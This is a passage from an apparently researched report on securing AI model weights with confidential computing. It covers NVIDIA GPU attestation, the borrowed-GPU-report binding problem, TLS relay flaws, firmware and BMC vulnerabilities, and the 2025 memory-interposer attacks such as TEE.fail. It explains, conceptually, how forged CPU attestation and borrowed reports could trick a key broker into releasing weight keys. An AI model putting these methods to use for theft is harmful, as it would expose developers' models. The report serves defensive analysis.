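NVIDIA also overstates the local verifier's independence. Its *Integration Options* says the verifier doesn't depend on the network after set-up and recommends it for isolated networks. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the verifier calling NVIDIA's manifest and revocation services. Trust Outpost suits isolated sites better because it stores the data from both services, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost.

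Intel's combined check starts with a nonce from Trust Authority. Intel's client collects evidence from the CVM and the GPU and sends it to Trust Authority, which checks the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and places NVIDIA's token inside its own. In the 2023 design, a broker releases the keys into the CVM only after both checks pass, and the application exits if it does not get them. Yeluri and colleagues planned to support the H100 in the first half of 2024. By June 2026, Intel listed the H100 and the Blackwell B200 as validated.

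The combined service is convenient, but it can fail whenever either company's service does. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, and if NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the answer arrives. Intel's optional local verifier removes the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. One request covers at most eight GPUs, so a developer whose model runs on more would have to send several requests and make sure that they included every GPU.

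Access to NVIDIA's services also depends on NVIDIA's terms. NVIDIA announced it would require account keys for all three services from 15 August 2025. Intel's 2026 documentation still lists the NRAS key as optional, but warns that NVIDIA may slow down requests without one. Depending on NVIDIA does not itself help a thief, but a developer that cannot restart its servers during an NVIDIA outage will be tempted to build an exception into its broker.

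### The binding problem

A GPU report identifies a chip and its state, but not the CVM using the chip. An attacker can therefore "borrow" a valid report from a different GPU, as researchers did in one of the physical attacks of autumn 2025, according to Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The article lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected.

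Suppose the operator has two machines, one with a genuine H100 in confidential mode and the other with a CPU that passes attestation but a GPU with its protections switched off. The broker sends its nonce to the second machine, which forwards it to the H100 in the first. The H100 signs a fresh, correct report. The second machine attaches the report to its own CPU evidence, receives the key and loads the weights onto the unprotected GPU, where the operator can read them.

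Putting the same nonce in both reports doesn't prevent this, because it proves that both chips answered the same request but not that they are connected to each other. Intel's combined token has the same limitation if it only shows that each piece of evidence passed its own check.

The trick works only if the second machine runs altered software. NVIDIA's genuine driver would request the report from the GPU it had opened its encrypted session with, and the CPU report is supposed to prove that the CVM contains the genuine driver. The two reports are therefore linked only through the CPU. Someone who can forge a CPU report, or get altered software past the developer's checks, can pair the CPU report with a report from any healthy GPU.

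Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for the combined result in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) want the broker to release secrets only if the CPU, the CVM and all its GPUs are "provably bound" to each other. Their format has a field for this, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown".

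The field is optional, and the draft specifies how to state that the parts are bound but not how a verifier should prove it. A broker would have to withhold the key if the field were missing or "unknown", and trust the verifier if it were "true". The broker should also read the detailed results. In the draft's illustrative result, the CPU has a positive overall status although its security updates are marked as out of date, with two Intel advisories attached. A broker that checked only the overall status would release the key to such a machine.

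Kostal and colleagues also assume a simpler machine than frontier models need. The set of GPUs must not change after the CVM starts, and the GPUs must not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. GPUs running a frontier model do share confidential data over such links. The draft applies to Intel TDX on Azure, has no formal standing at the IETF and expires on 22 November 2026 unless it is renewed.

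There is no good public evidence that NVIDIA's 2026 software can prove that a GPU's report and a CPU's measurements come from the same machine. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of a new attestation toolkit in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March. Its 2026 account of the process describes a bundle that combines the report and the measurements, but doesn't describe such a proof.

The position is equally unclear for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. One possible solution is TDISP, an industry standard under which the CPU's security firmware helps connect a device directly to a CVM's private memory. If the CPU enforced that connection and reported which GPU was connected, borrowing a report from another machine would be much harder. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a field that can show whether a connection uses TDISP or a bounce buffer, so a broker could require TDISP. Gu and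 colleagues could not test NVIDIA's version of TDISP because it was unavailable on their machine.

Cloud companies can supply some of the missing evidence. Rezabek et al. (2026) point out that Google signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its CVMs, and that Microsoft runs a service that issues attestation tokens. This can help show that a CVM is in a known company's data centre rather than at a site an attacker controls. The developer must then trust the cloud company to look after the hardware, but doesn't have to let it see the weights.

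### The same problem on the network

The broker also needs to know that the machine it is connected to produced the evidence. Some products put the attestation evidence into the opening exchange of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches protocol designs for attacks, to examine seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None of them prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one.

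The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. SC Magazine UK, a security trade publication, lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, reports that a proposed replacement has not fixed the problem either, because the value that links the evidence to the connection still contains no secret shared by the two sides.

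Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, replied that the researchers had broken one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. This seems right, and a broker can avoid much of the danger by encrypting the weight key with a public key from the CPU report, because a malicious server that relayed the evidence could not decrypt it. But the customers of an AI service send their prompts over such connections, so they depend on the protocol being correct.

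### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers that hand their models to customers who run the hardware. The manifest is a signed set of conditions under which the broker may release the decryption key. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said it "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer's data from the model.

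Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange. The protected workload asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU's evidence, and the GPU's if the developer requires it, ties the challenge to a measurement of the running workload and to a transport key for that launch. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weight key for that workload. If it finds any mismatch, it releases no key.

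This design protects against replayed reports and against keys being delivered to the wrong workload. It does not by itself solve the borrowed-GPU problem, because a GPU in another machine could sign the same challenge. The standard also lets the developer withdraw access when conditions change. In practice, the broker can only refuse later requests, because it cannot take back a key that a dishonest recipient has stored.

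OPAQUE published the standard as a developer preview with a Python toolkit and a public suite of 91 tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The tests give the software invented evidence, signed under synthetic root certificates, and check that it makes the right decision. They don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder instead of a real key.

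A broker could therefore pass all 91 tests without ever contacting a GPU. The suite is still useful because an error in the broker's logic could release the key to the wrong machine even if the chips worked perfectly. But a developer would have to run a separate test on the server it plans to use.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching files show that others can reproduce the software from its source. The hardware runs are more relevant, but the word "separate" makes it unclear whether any run checked a CPU and a GPU together, which is where the binding problem arises.

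### What a valid signature cannot show

NVIDIA's firmware, like the developer's approved software, can have a flaw even when its measurements are correct. NVIDIA can revoke the manifest once it learns of the flaw, but an attacker who finds the flaw first can exploit it until then.

A signature also does not show who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes proof of what software is running from proof of physical custody. A GPU in a guarded building and one on an attacker's workbench can send equally valid reports. Guards, cameras and inspections can provide evidence about custody, but the broker's check does not include that evidence unless someone adds it.

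The most serious limit is that verification assumes only the genuine chip can use its signing key. As Help Net Security notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the key. With an extracted CPU key, the attacker can answer a fresh nonce, claim any software measurement and specify their own public key for the delivery. To obtain the weights, they would need the broker to accept this forged report only once, together with a report from any healthy GPU. Revocation would stop the attack only after the manufacturer learned which key was stolen.

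## Firmware and the root of trust: what outsiders have been able to check

Firmware is the hardest part of a GPU for an outsider to trust. One serious flaw in it could defeat isolation, encryption and attestation together. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the guest operating system, but supplies the GPU's firmware as machine code, which is much harder to examine. Even the kernel module's source comes with a closed file containing the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP).

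Attestation doesn't remove the need to trust this code, because a correctly measured release can still contain bugs. The GPU also measures its firmware only at startup. If the firmware mishandles an unusual message from the host, an attacker could send that message a week after startup and take control of the processor that receives it, and the measurements would still match.

### Studying a closed system from outside

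Much of what outsiders know about this firmware comes from a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University. The researchers first released it as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and later revised it as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

The researchers could not read the firmware, so they worked mainly from the driver. They added code to the kernel module to record what it sent to the GPU and what came back. The commands appear in these records as numbers, which the researchers identified by extracting the codes for 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's development kit. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor to find out what a dishonest host would see.

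This method did not work for the traffic of ordinary applications, because a closed-source part of CUDA handles it. Earlier researchers had noticed that this part calls OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library. Gu and colleagues substituted their own version of OpenSSL that logged every call. From the log they could see which keys CUDA used, but not any data that CUDA sent without calling OpenSSL.

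The team could not find out how NVIDIA installs or updates the firmware on SEC2, the security processor with access to the GPU's most important secret, its fused identity key. They assumed that the GSP checks NVIDIA's signature on this firmware before starting it, as happens elsewhere in the start-up sequence. That is likely, but customers have no public description of how NVIDIA maintains the firmware.

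### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU. The table lists what the host could still see or change in each.

| Traffic | Purpose | What remained exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Setting up the GPU and managing its resources | Message lengths, queue positions and other labels, some of which the host can alter |
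| Memory transfers through the GSP | Moving small amounts of data to and from protected memory | The time each transfer takes |
| Memory-fault reports | Telling the driver that a program used an invalid address | A counter that moves when a new report arrives |
| Unified memory | Moving data between CPU and GPU as a program needs it | Control fields of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Erasing memory that a program has released | The erase commands, which the host can read but not forge, and the completion signals |
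| CUDA application traffic | Loading the model, its data and its programs | Unknown |

The unencrypted labels on the GSP's commands revealed each command's length as well as its position in a queue. For longer messages, the researchers could identify the type of command with high accuracy from the length alone. They recommended encrypting the labels as well as the contents.

The timing test covered 4,394 transfers over the life of one confidential virtual machine (CVM), 453 of them reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the command took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. NVIDIA could hide the difference by making every transfer take equally long or by adding random delays.

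Unified memory lets a program use one set of addresses for both CPU and GPU memory. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver sets it up by sending signed commands to SEC2, which opens further channels for the encrypted work. The host can change the fields SEC2 uses to locate its next commands, but it cannot forge the driver's signature, so SEC2 rejects any commands the host invents.

In the first version of the study, Gu and colleagues regarded tampering with these fields as a way to disrupt the service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. In the revised version, although the weakness had not changed, they concluded that the exposed fields compromise confidentiality and that tampering partly undermines the integrity of execution. Without a specification from NVIDIA, even researchers who have studied the system closely can struggle to judge how serious such a leak is.

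Memory scrubbing has a similar gap. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it cannot protect the signal to the driver that an erasure has finished. The researchers thought a host might exploit this and wanted NVIDIA to explain why SEC2 lacks encryption. They also found an improvement in newer drivers, which reserve two keys for scrubbing, whereas older drivers signed the erase commands with a key also used for other work. One of the new keys was not yet in use, and they speculated that NVIDIA might later use it to encrypt the commands.

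The CUDA path matters most for weights, but Gu and colleagues could say the least about it. They identified five kinds of data that need protection on this path: the user's data (including weights), the program's code, its arguments, its launch settings and the command queues. They saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which suggests that the weights travel encrypted. But they describe their account of how CUDA protects each kind of data as reasoned speculation.

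The researchers reported all their security findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither version of the study records a reply, so it is unclear which findings NVIDIA accepts as flaws and which it considers harmless.

None of the six tests exposed a key or any protected data, which is encouraging. However, the tests covered the messages entering and leaving the GPU, not the firmware that processes them. They would probably miss a bug in the GSP or SEC2, and such a bug could be far more serious than a readable label.

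### The management controller

A data-centre server also contains firmware that NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not cover. The most exposed firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets technicians operate the server remotely, even when the server is off. Operators can also use the BMC to switch the H100's confidential mode on or off.

NVIDIA's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware and built nine working exploits, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of machines.

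Attackers have already used such flaws. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC vulnerability to its catalogue of known exploited flaws for the first time. The vulnerability, CVE-2024-54085, lets a remote attacker bypass the login in MegaRAC, BMC firmware made by AMI. It has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, says that MegaRAC is widespread in data centres and likely to be present in AI infrastructure.

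Patches for BMCs have not always worked. Supermicro, a major server maker, patched one flaw in January 2025. Researchers at Binarly, another firmware-security company, then found a way around the patch and a second, similar flaw. PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*, a Polish news report, explains that both flaws were in the code that checks the signature on new firmware. An attacker could add malicious code without invalidating the signature, and that code would survive wiping the server's disks.

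Binarly found hundreds of affected Supermicro products. Supermicro issued new patches, but the researchers warned that these might not block every variation. Binarly has since announced two more flaws in Supermicro BMCs that let attackers install malicious firmware.

Code that survives a disk wipe is a particular problem in the cloud, where providers often give one customer a whole GPU server and later reassign it to another. If the first customer plants code in the firmware, the next customer inherits it.

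If a developer uses confidential computing, a compromised BMC should not be enough to expose the weights. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can use the BMC to change the GPU's settings and can also replace its firmware. The attestation report would show either change, so a well-configured key broker would withhold the key.

The BMC is still a good starting point for an attack. Someone who controls it can take their time looking for a flaw in the CPU's or GPU's firmware, or wait for the developer to relax the broker's policy during an outage. The CPU and GPU reports do not show what the BMC is running, so the developer has to rely on the operator's assurance that it is up to date. On an ordinary server, an attacker who takes over the host from the BMC can read the weights directly.

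### Eclypsium's demonstration with NVIDIA

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration it had carried out in partnership with NVIDIA. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents it as evidence that an attacker could alter a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting the change.

After the researchers remotely altered a model's weights, it gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a report by CNN. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

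To do this, an attacker generally needs network access to either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor in the server that helps run the data centre. Certain security settings must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the server's memory directly. The attack takes less than a minute, and the person using the model sees nothing unusual.

Eclypsium tested altering a model's answers rather than stealing the model, but an attacker who can read the memory can also copy its contents. Copying a frontier model would probably be harder to hide than changing some of its weights, because the attacker would have to send terabytes of data out over the data centre's network.

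Confidential computing should block this route, because the CPU keeps other devices out of a CVM's private memory. NVIDIA normally lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode prevents this, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change this restriction to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. If it does, the firmware of the network devices that gain access could become part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

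NVIDIA responded that its review of the "hypothetical scenarios" had found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can stop the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the work for CNN, agreed that the technique was essentially the same as earlier direct-memory attacks, but saw no reason to doubt the results. These views are compatible, since Eclypsium showed what a known technique can do to a model. The remaining question is how often operators leave the necessary protections off. Eclypsium says the controls' effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

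Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells continuous monitoring of data-centre firmware, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a programme for startups. NVIDIA had announced a security platform against hardware attacks the month before the demonstration. A developer should not treat the demonstration as an independent test of the GPU's confidential mode, although these interests don't make the results wrong.

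Eclypsium's executives said they had briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA. In the summer of 2026, security researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities that, according to CNN, give attackers a way into the systems Eclypsium studied.

### A flaw in NVIDIA's monitoring software

A high severity score does not necessarily mean that model weights are at risk. For example, on 28 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-47483, that it rated 8.2 out of 10. The flaw is in DCGM Exporter, a server program that reports each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors. An attacker can crash the program without logging in, and might slow down other work on the server, but the flaw does not give access to the GPU's protected memory.

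Researchers at a company called Lava, who found a vulnerability in NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software, also found that many operators had left the software open to the internet. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports more than 2,000 such servers, with over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, including H100s and Blackwell Ultra B300s. None of the servers required a password, and they revealed each GPU's exact model and unique identity.

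Another monitoring program, Node Exporter, was publicly accessible on 12,096 servers with NVIDIA network adapters and revealed the adapters' firmware versions. A thief could use such information to find machines with valuable hardware and outdated firmware. The cloud company Voltage Park said its customers had installed every DCGM Exporter that was exposed on its machines. A developer that rents a server therefore has to check its own monitoring tools as well as the operator's firmware.

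### Open designs and independent review

Outsiders could check a chip's root of trust more thoroughly if its maker used a published design. OpenTitan, a project Google launched in 2019, publishes one, including its firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an open design for a smaller block that manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. The block establishes the chip's identity and records measurements of its firmware, and attestation depends on both.

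The H100 came out before Caliptra and uses NVIDIA's own security processors. Some servers also have an external root-of-trust chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which adds a second check against tampering but does not let outsiders read NVIDIA's code.

Even an open root of trust would leave much that outsiders could not check. On a GPU with a Caliptra block, they could read the code that records the measurements, but the firmware that manages the GPU's memory and encrypted traffic could remain closed. They would also have to trust that the factory had built the chip according to the published design.

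Independent reviewers can examine firmware even if the manufacturer doesn't publish its code. The Open Compute Project, an industry organisation for data-centre hardware, runs a programme called SAFE, in which approved security companies examine a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report. The report identifies the exact version reviewed, so a key broker could in principle refuse any version that had not passed a review. Such a review could also meet RAND's SL4 requirement for source-code audits, if it covered all the firmware in the TCB.

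Review is also faster than new hardware, because it can start with GPUs already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new security component to all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. Their estimates are for a different device, which would let AI developers prove how they use their chips, but a manufacturer adding any new root of trust would face similar delays.

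Their report also describes a physical attack that neither review nor publication would prevent. Briefly disturbing the power supply while an unprotected chip is checking a signature may cause the chip to accept altered firmware. NVIDIA says it added countermeasures against such faults in its Turing and Ampere generations, but does not report how well they performed in tests. The attacker would also have to prevent the altered firmware from changing the measurements, or attestation would reveal it.

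### Openness and secrecy

NVIDIA has said little in public about why it keeps so much of its firmware closed. Nertney's white paper gave one reason, that encrypted firmware is harder to search for vulnerabilities. There are probably commercial reasons too, since competitors could learn from the firmware how NVIDIA's chips work. Petrie and Aarne expect proprietary designs to make it harder to add open security hardware.

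The security argument for keeping firmware secret has some merit. Finding a flaw in encrypted machine code takes far more skill and time than finding it in published source code, and many thieves would give up. Publication could also reveal a flaw in the permanent start-up code, which NVIDIA cannot change in GPUs it has already sold. And publishing source code does not guarantee that anyone competent will review it.

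Secrecy is a weaker defence against the attackers RAND places at SL4 and SL5. A state can pay specialists to analyse the firmware for years, or it can steal the source code. The criminal group INC Ransom claims to have stolen about 650 gigabytes of NVIDIA's data. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reports that the claimed material includes firmware and debugging files for BMCs and other server components, and documents on the Vera Rubin generation. NVIDIA has not confirmed the theft. The list does not include the firmware of the GPU's security processors, and the screenshots the group published mostly show hardware and manufacturing documents. But a theft of that kind would give criminals information that independent researchers cannot get.

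Secrecy also prevents customers from ruling out a deliberate backdoor. Petrie and Aarne want the security hardware they propose to be open source partly for this reason, since rival governments would have to rely on it. They suggest that a manufacturer could publish only a separate security block and keep the rest of the chip private. An American AI developer may trust NVIDIA not to plant a backdoor, but it still needs some assurance that NVIDIA has not made a serious mistake. The 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's own researchers found in BMC firmware suggest that skilled reviewers with enough time often find such mistakes.

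A confidential audit by an independent company, with a published result, would keep most of the benefit of secrecy while reducing the need to trust NVIDIA's own testing. The auditors could settle the questions that Gu and colleagues could not answer: what the 1,042 readable registers contain, how SEC2 gets its firmware, and whether CUDA encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. A developer that buys or rents many GPUs is in a good position to ask for such an audit and could refuse to load its most valuable weights without one.

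## The physical attacks of autumn 2025 and the vendors' replies

The GPU's protection depends on the CPU, which even a perfect audit of NVIDIA's firmware would not cover. In autumn 2025, academic researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the CPU's main memory: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. None of them targets the GPU directly, but TEE.fail also used its results to bypass NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

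### Three attacks on the CPU's memory

In all three attacks, the researchers fitted an interposer between a server's CPU and its memory, so an attacker has to open the server. TEE.fail also modified the host's operating system, which confidential computing already assumes an attacker can do.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2020) had already shown how to spy on an enclave, the protected area that Intel's SGX creates for a single program. The CPU did not encrypt the addresses it sent to memory, so an attacker could see which parts of its memory the program was using.

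The equipment has since become much cheaper. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The paper describes one built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 and says that hobbyists could do the same. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its module costs less than 50 euros.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory and CPUs | What the researchers obtained |
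|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4; third-generation Intel Xeon | Data protected by SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | DDR4; third-generation Intel Xeon, and AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects; a way past SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR5; fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD CVM |

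According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM builds on BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which the same team broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but these check for tampering only when the server starts, so the new module gets past them.

Of these attacks, TEE.fail matters most for GPUs because it works on DDR5, the newer generation of memory. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers call this difference critical because the CPUs that support Intel TDX use DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the later Xeon 6 as affected. The first two, Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, are the Intel CPUs that NVIDIA first paired with the H100 for confidential computing.

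*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists both TEE.fail and Battering RAM as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

A server CPU encrypts each piece of data using a secret key and the data's memory address. If a program writes the same data to the same address again, the CPU produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted data). Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

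Suppose a program stores its latest answer to a yes-or-no question at address 40 and a different answer at address 41. The ciphertexts in this table are invented.

| Step | Address | Data | What the interposer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | yes | 7F |
| 2 | 40 | no | C2 |
| 3 | 40 | yes | 7F |
| 4 | 41 | yes | 19 |

An attacker who knows that the answer in step 1 was "yes" can read step 3 without the key. The attacker learns nothing from step 4 yet, because the same answer encrypts differently at another address. The attacker builds a dictionary for each address by matching known data to ciphertexts. Intel describes WireTap this way and says it works on "low entropy" data, which has few possible values.

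A cryptographic key has too many possible values to list in a dictionary. But software that signs a message often processes its key in small pieces, and each piece determines which of a few stored values the software reads next. An observer who recognises those values can recover the key piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key this way while the CPU produced a single signature.

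The encryption also doesn't detect replay. After step 2, an attacker who can write to memory could put back the old ciphertext, 7F. The CPU would decrypt it as "yes", with no record that the program had since changed its answer to "no". Battering RAM, a related attack, makes several addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the CPU does not guard.

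The encrypted link between the CVM and the GPU has neither weakness, because AES-GCM uses a new initialization vector for every message and a tag that exposes tampering. Doing the same for main memory would require storing and checking extra data for every small block. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it protected only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel stopped doing this when it extended SGX to a terabyte of memory on servers.

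### Reading weights inside a genuine machine

An attacker who can open the server that runs the model could try to read its weights as they pass through the CVM's memory. A dictionary of ciphertexts and their plaintexts would probably not work, because the CPU encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and the eight two-byte weights that fit in 16 bytes have too many possible combinations. Once the model has loaded, its weights are unencrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which an interposer on the CPU's memory cannot reach.

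Repeated ciphertexts can still leak information about a model that runs on a CPU. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights from such patterns. This kind of leak should be less dangerous on an H100, which uses its own memory for the model's arithmetic.

The attacker would do better to steal a key. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain system that protects user data with SGX. They took one computer's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. In a model-serving CVM, the equivalent would be the private key it uses to receive the weight key from the broker.

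Write access would be even more useful to an attacker, who might alter the CVM's memory to take over the NVIDIA driver and make the GPU send the weights back. This danger is an inference from the three teams' published results, which concern keys and protected memory, not the theft of a model.

### Sending weights to a false machine

The attacker can also trick the key broker into treating an unprotected machine as a genuine one, without attacking the developer's servers. To do this, they can buy a server with a suitable Intel CPU and attack it in their own workshop.

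Both SGX and TDX rely on one Intel-signed program to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that program's key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its best status. They could then sign any report they liked and attach it to unprotected software running on any CPU.

The GPU cannot compensate for a false CPU report, because only the CPU can attest to the driver. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, describes the H100's dependence on a trusted CPU as a structural limitation.

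Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running programs in TDX. They paired their forged CPU reports with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one for hosting code notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection.

A key broker deceived in this way would encrypt the weight key for the attacker, who could then decrypt a copy of the weight files on an ordinary computer.

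This is the more serious danger, because guards at the real data centre can't prevent it. The attacker needs only one vulnerable CPU and can take as long as necessary, and the broker's log would show what looks like a normal start-up.

AMD's design protected its attestation keys better against the 2025 attacks. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where a physical attack can expose them. Unmitigated Risk says TEE.fail extracted AMD's attestation keys too, but in the TEE.fail paper Chuang and colleagues report taking only keys that belonged to software inside the CVM. An attacker could use those keys to harm a genuine machine but not to impersonate one.

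This advantage ended for one AMD generation in May 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan CPUs. The attack runs the attacker's code on the CPU's security processor, then reads out the secret seed from which the CPU derives its attestation key. As the title suggests, a CPU attacked this way can still appear fully updated.

A developer should now configure its broker to reject Milan, one of the first CPUs that NVIDIA supported for the H100's confidential mode, because AMD cannot replace a secret built into CPUs it has already sold. Anyone who can run the attack remotely also does not have to open the server.

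### The chipmakers' replies

Intel responded that WireTap and Battering RAM both fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, and pointed out that it had said so in a 2021 publication. The encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no integrity or replay protection. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On 28 October 2025, it added that TEE.fail did not change its position.

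AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

NVIDIA set out its threat model in 2023, before any of these attacks, and it is hard to reconcile with Intel's and AMD's. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100's confidential mode listed physical attacks among the risks that ordinary virtual machines don't protect against. In the white paper, Nertney also expected the system to resist an interposer on the CPU's memory, an attack that Intel and AMD both exclude from their threat models.

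A hobbyist can build the equipment for TEE.fail for under $1,000, so calling the attack "sophisticated" would be generous. NVIDIA could still argue that it is one of the "sophisticated" physical attacks that the white paper puts out of scope.

Intel's and AMD's replies are consistent with their earlier documents, which gave fair warning to customers who read them closely. But many customers use confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. Developers also can't judge from a threat model how likely an attack is, because it covers only what the manufacturer promises.

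Manufacturers cannot easily fix CPUs already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 CPUs, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode detects altered memory, so it probably would not stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic.

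Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 CPUs, prevents the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. An interposer can still read the ciphertext directly from the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted keys with the feature present. In September 2026, Sakurai judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### Checking who controls the machine

Most mitigations proposed since then are meant to establish who controls a machine, because its hardware cannot protect against someone who opens it. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the machines they control during attestation. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure locations, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

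Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, built a version that works with CPUs from different makers. A data centre's operator signs a certificate for each CPU's unique identity number. A verifier first checks the normal attestation report, then checks the CPU's number against the operator's certificate. This should work even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the CPU it came from. A key taken from a server in the attacker's workshop would trace back to a CPU that the operator has not certified.

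The check added only about 5 milliseconds to each verification in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines at Google and Microsoft. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate at once if it suspects a machine, without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke the key.

Intel and AMD have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, but only for SGX and TDX. AMD can issue a registered cloud company a special attestation key that shows a report came from that company's machines. According to Sakurai, AMD intends these keys for cloud companies rather than for any organisation that wants one.

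All of these checks identify the CPU. If a broker also listed the GPUs it accepts, borrowing a report would be harder, but the broker would still have no proof that the listed GPU and CPU were in the same server.

### The replies in three settings

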